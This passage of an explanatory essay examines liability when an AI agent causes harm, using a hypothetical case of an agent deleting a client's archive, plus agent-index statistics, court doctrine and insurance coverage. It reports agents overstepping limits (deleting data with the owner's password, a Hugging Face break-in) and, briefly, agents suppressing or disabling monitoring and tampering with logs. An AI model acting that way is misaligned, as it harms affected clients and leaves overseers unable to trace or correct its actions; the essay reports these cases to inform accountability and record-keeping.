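All of these disputes would be easier with good records. For the archive, the client's lawyer would want at least the following.

| What the court needs to know | Record that would show it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Which command deleted the folder | Log of tool calls and their results | O, if S's scaffold keeps one |
| What the model had to go on | The full prompt, with standing instructions and tool descriptions | M and O, until they delete it |
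| Which model wrote the command | Exact model version at that time | M, and perhaps O |
| Whether anybody could have stopped it | Approval settings, with a dated history of changes | O |
| Who used the password | The storage system's access log | O or its storage supplier |

The last of these shows why an agent needs its own identity. O gave the agent O's password, so the storage log would record that O deleted the folder, as if an employee had done it by hand. If the agent had a separate account, the log would at least show that software did it. The account could also include a reference to the agent's scaffold and model, which is roughly what Srinivasan wants regulators to require.

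The settings history is probably the easiest record to lose. O could turn on the approval prompts the morning after the accident, and a settings file that shows only current values would make O look careful.

Delay can also make the harm harder to trace. By default, OpenAI has kept what business customers send to its models for up to 30 days, and some customers arrange for it to keep nothing. Nobody had opened the client's folder for three years, so the client could easily take more than a month to notice that it was gone. By then M might no longer have its copy of the conversation. O might not have one either, because an agent told to free up space is likely to delete old log files early.

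More capable agents might interfere with the records during a task. Boone reports that, according to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI found in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A log is therefore much better evidence if the agent can't write to the system that stores it. Such a system costs little, but S's scaffold runs on O's machine, so O would have to set it up.

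*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has the best figures on how rare such safeguards are. It covers 30 prominent agents and draws on public documents and correspondence with the developers. For 12 agents, the researchers found either no usage monitoring or only a notice when users reached their limit. For 21, they found no documentation that the agent tells users or third parties by default that they are dealing with an AI. Only seven had published stable technical identifiers that a website could use to recognise them.

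Disclosure about safety was equally thin. Of the 13 agents in the index with the highest levels of autonomy, only four had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself, rather than the model inside it. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and there was no information about outside testing for 23. Developers may have better records than they publish, and a court could order them to hand these over, but O has to choose its agent before any lawsuit, using only public information. The index concentrates on well-known products, and a scaffold like S's would probably do worse.

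*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal by Harvard researchers Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain to sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether an owner can be held accountable for them. They base their categories on medieval English animal law. A harmless system with a known owner is a Pomeranian, and a dangerous one is a pit bull. A harmless system without an owner is a fox, which people tolerate, and a dangerous one is a wolf.

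The matplotlib agent seemed unowned, like a fox, for about a week, but it had an owner the whole time. Whether an agent counts as owned can therefore depend on what records exist, and a rule requiring agents to carry an owner's identity would move many of them from unowned to owned. Farrar presents the Hugging Face break-in as a version of the wolf scenario, but that seems wrong about ownership, because OpenAI announced within two weeks that the agents were its own.

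### When the records are missing

A claimant without logs may still be able to show fault. Anat Lior told Axios that courts don't always need to open the "black box" because they can infer fault from some events alone, such as a self-driving car running a red light. Existing law already allows this kind of inference, and judges seem inclined to work with existing law. A study of 559 federal court opinions involving AI, cited by Insurance Business, found that courts had mostly applied established doctrines.

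The inference is strongest against a defendant who controlled everything that could have gone wrong. OpenAI came close to having that control in the Hugging Face case. In the archive case, O, S and M can each blame the other two.

The client could try to get round this by citing a California case, *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944). A patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and couldn't say which of the doctors and nurses had caused it. The state's highest court let him sue all of those who had been in charge of him, and left it to them to explain what had happened. The client, who also had no way of watching, could ask for the same treatment. But courts have been wary of extending the case much beyond hospitals. The people in that operating room also knew one another, whereas M has never heard of the client and may know nothing about S.

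### Who can pay

OpenAI could pay for almost any ordinary accident. The matplotlib operator may be a student with a second-hand laptop, for all anyone knows.

Even companies with money are unsure how much they may owe. In documents for its planned share sale, Anthropic warned investors that its agents could expose it to large and unpredictable claims if they cause harm while acting for users. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, the company said it was uncertain who is liable and how far its contracts would protect it. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports that Anthropic regards liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question.

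*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) counts 93 pages of risks in the company's 335-page public filing of 26 October. One is that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". This warning isn't a forecast, because companies list every danger they can think of in these documents, partly to protect themselves if shareholders sue later. The filing's doubt about contracts is more informative, because it suggests that Anthropic doesn't count on its own user terms to hold.

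Insurance could fill the gap for smaller parties, but many of them don't know whether their policies cover AI. Insurance Business cites a report that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is "silent", meaning that the policies neither explicitly include nor exclude AI. In a survey by the broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already suffered losses linked to AI.

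If O has a professional liability policy that covers its mistakes and doesn't mention AI, the insurer may well have to pay for the agent's mistake, because courts tend to interpret unclear wording against the company that wrote it.

Insurers have started to remove the ambiguity. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley drew up a much broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies, which applies to claims based on any actual or alleged use of AI. Lior doubts that exclusions will spread as they did in the early days of cyber insurance, because AI is a general-purpose technology that businesses use for everything, and an insurer that excluded it all would have little left to sell. That may prove right over time, but a firm whose policy is renewed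 this year with the new wording would still lack cover for the excluded claims.

O's insurance might not cover the archive even without an AI exclusion. Standard American general liability insurance covers damage to tangible property, which it defines to exclude electronic data. Cyber insurance often pays only after an attack or a security failure, but nobody attacked O, and its agent used the correct password. O's professional policy is the most likely to pay, provided that looking after clients' files counts as one of its professional services.

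Some insurers sell cover for AI. Armilla, a Canadian start-up, has offered a policy through underwriters at Lloyd's of London since 2025. It was designed to pay when an AI tool performs worse than it did at the start, for instance if a chatbot that used to get 95% of its answers right drops to 85%. An agent that has destroyed something valuable in one clean-up out of 500 since the day O installed it hasn't got worse, so O could have bought a policy on those terms and still had to pay the client €40,000 itself.
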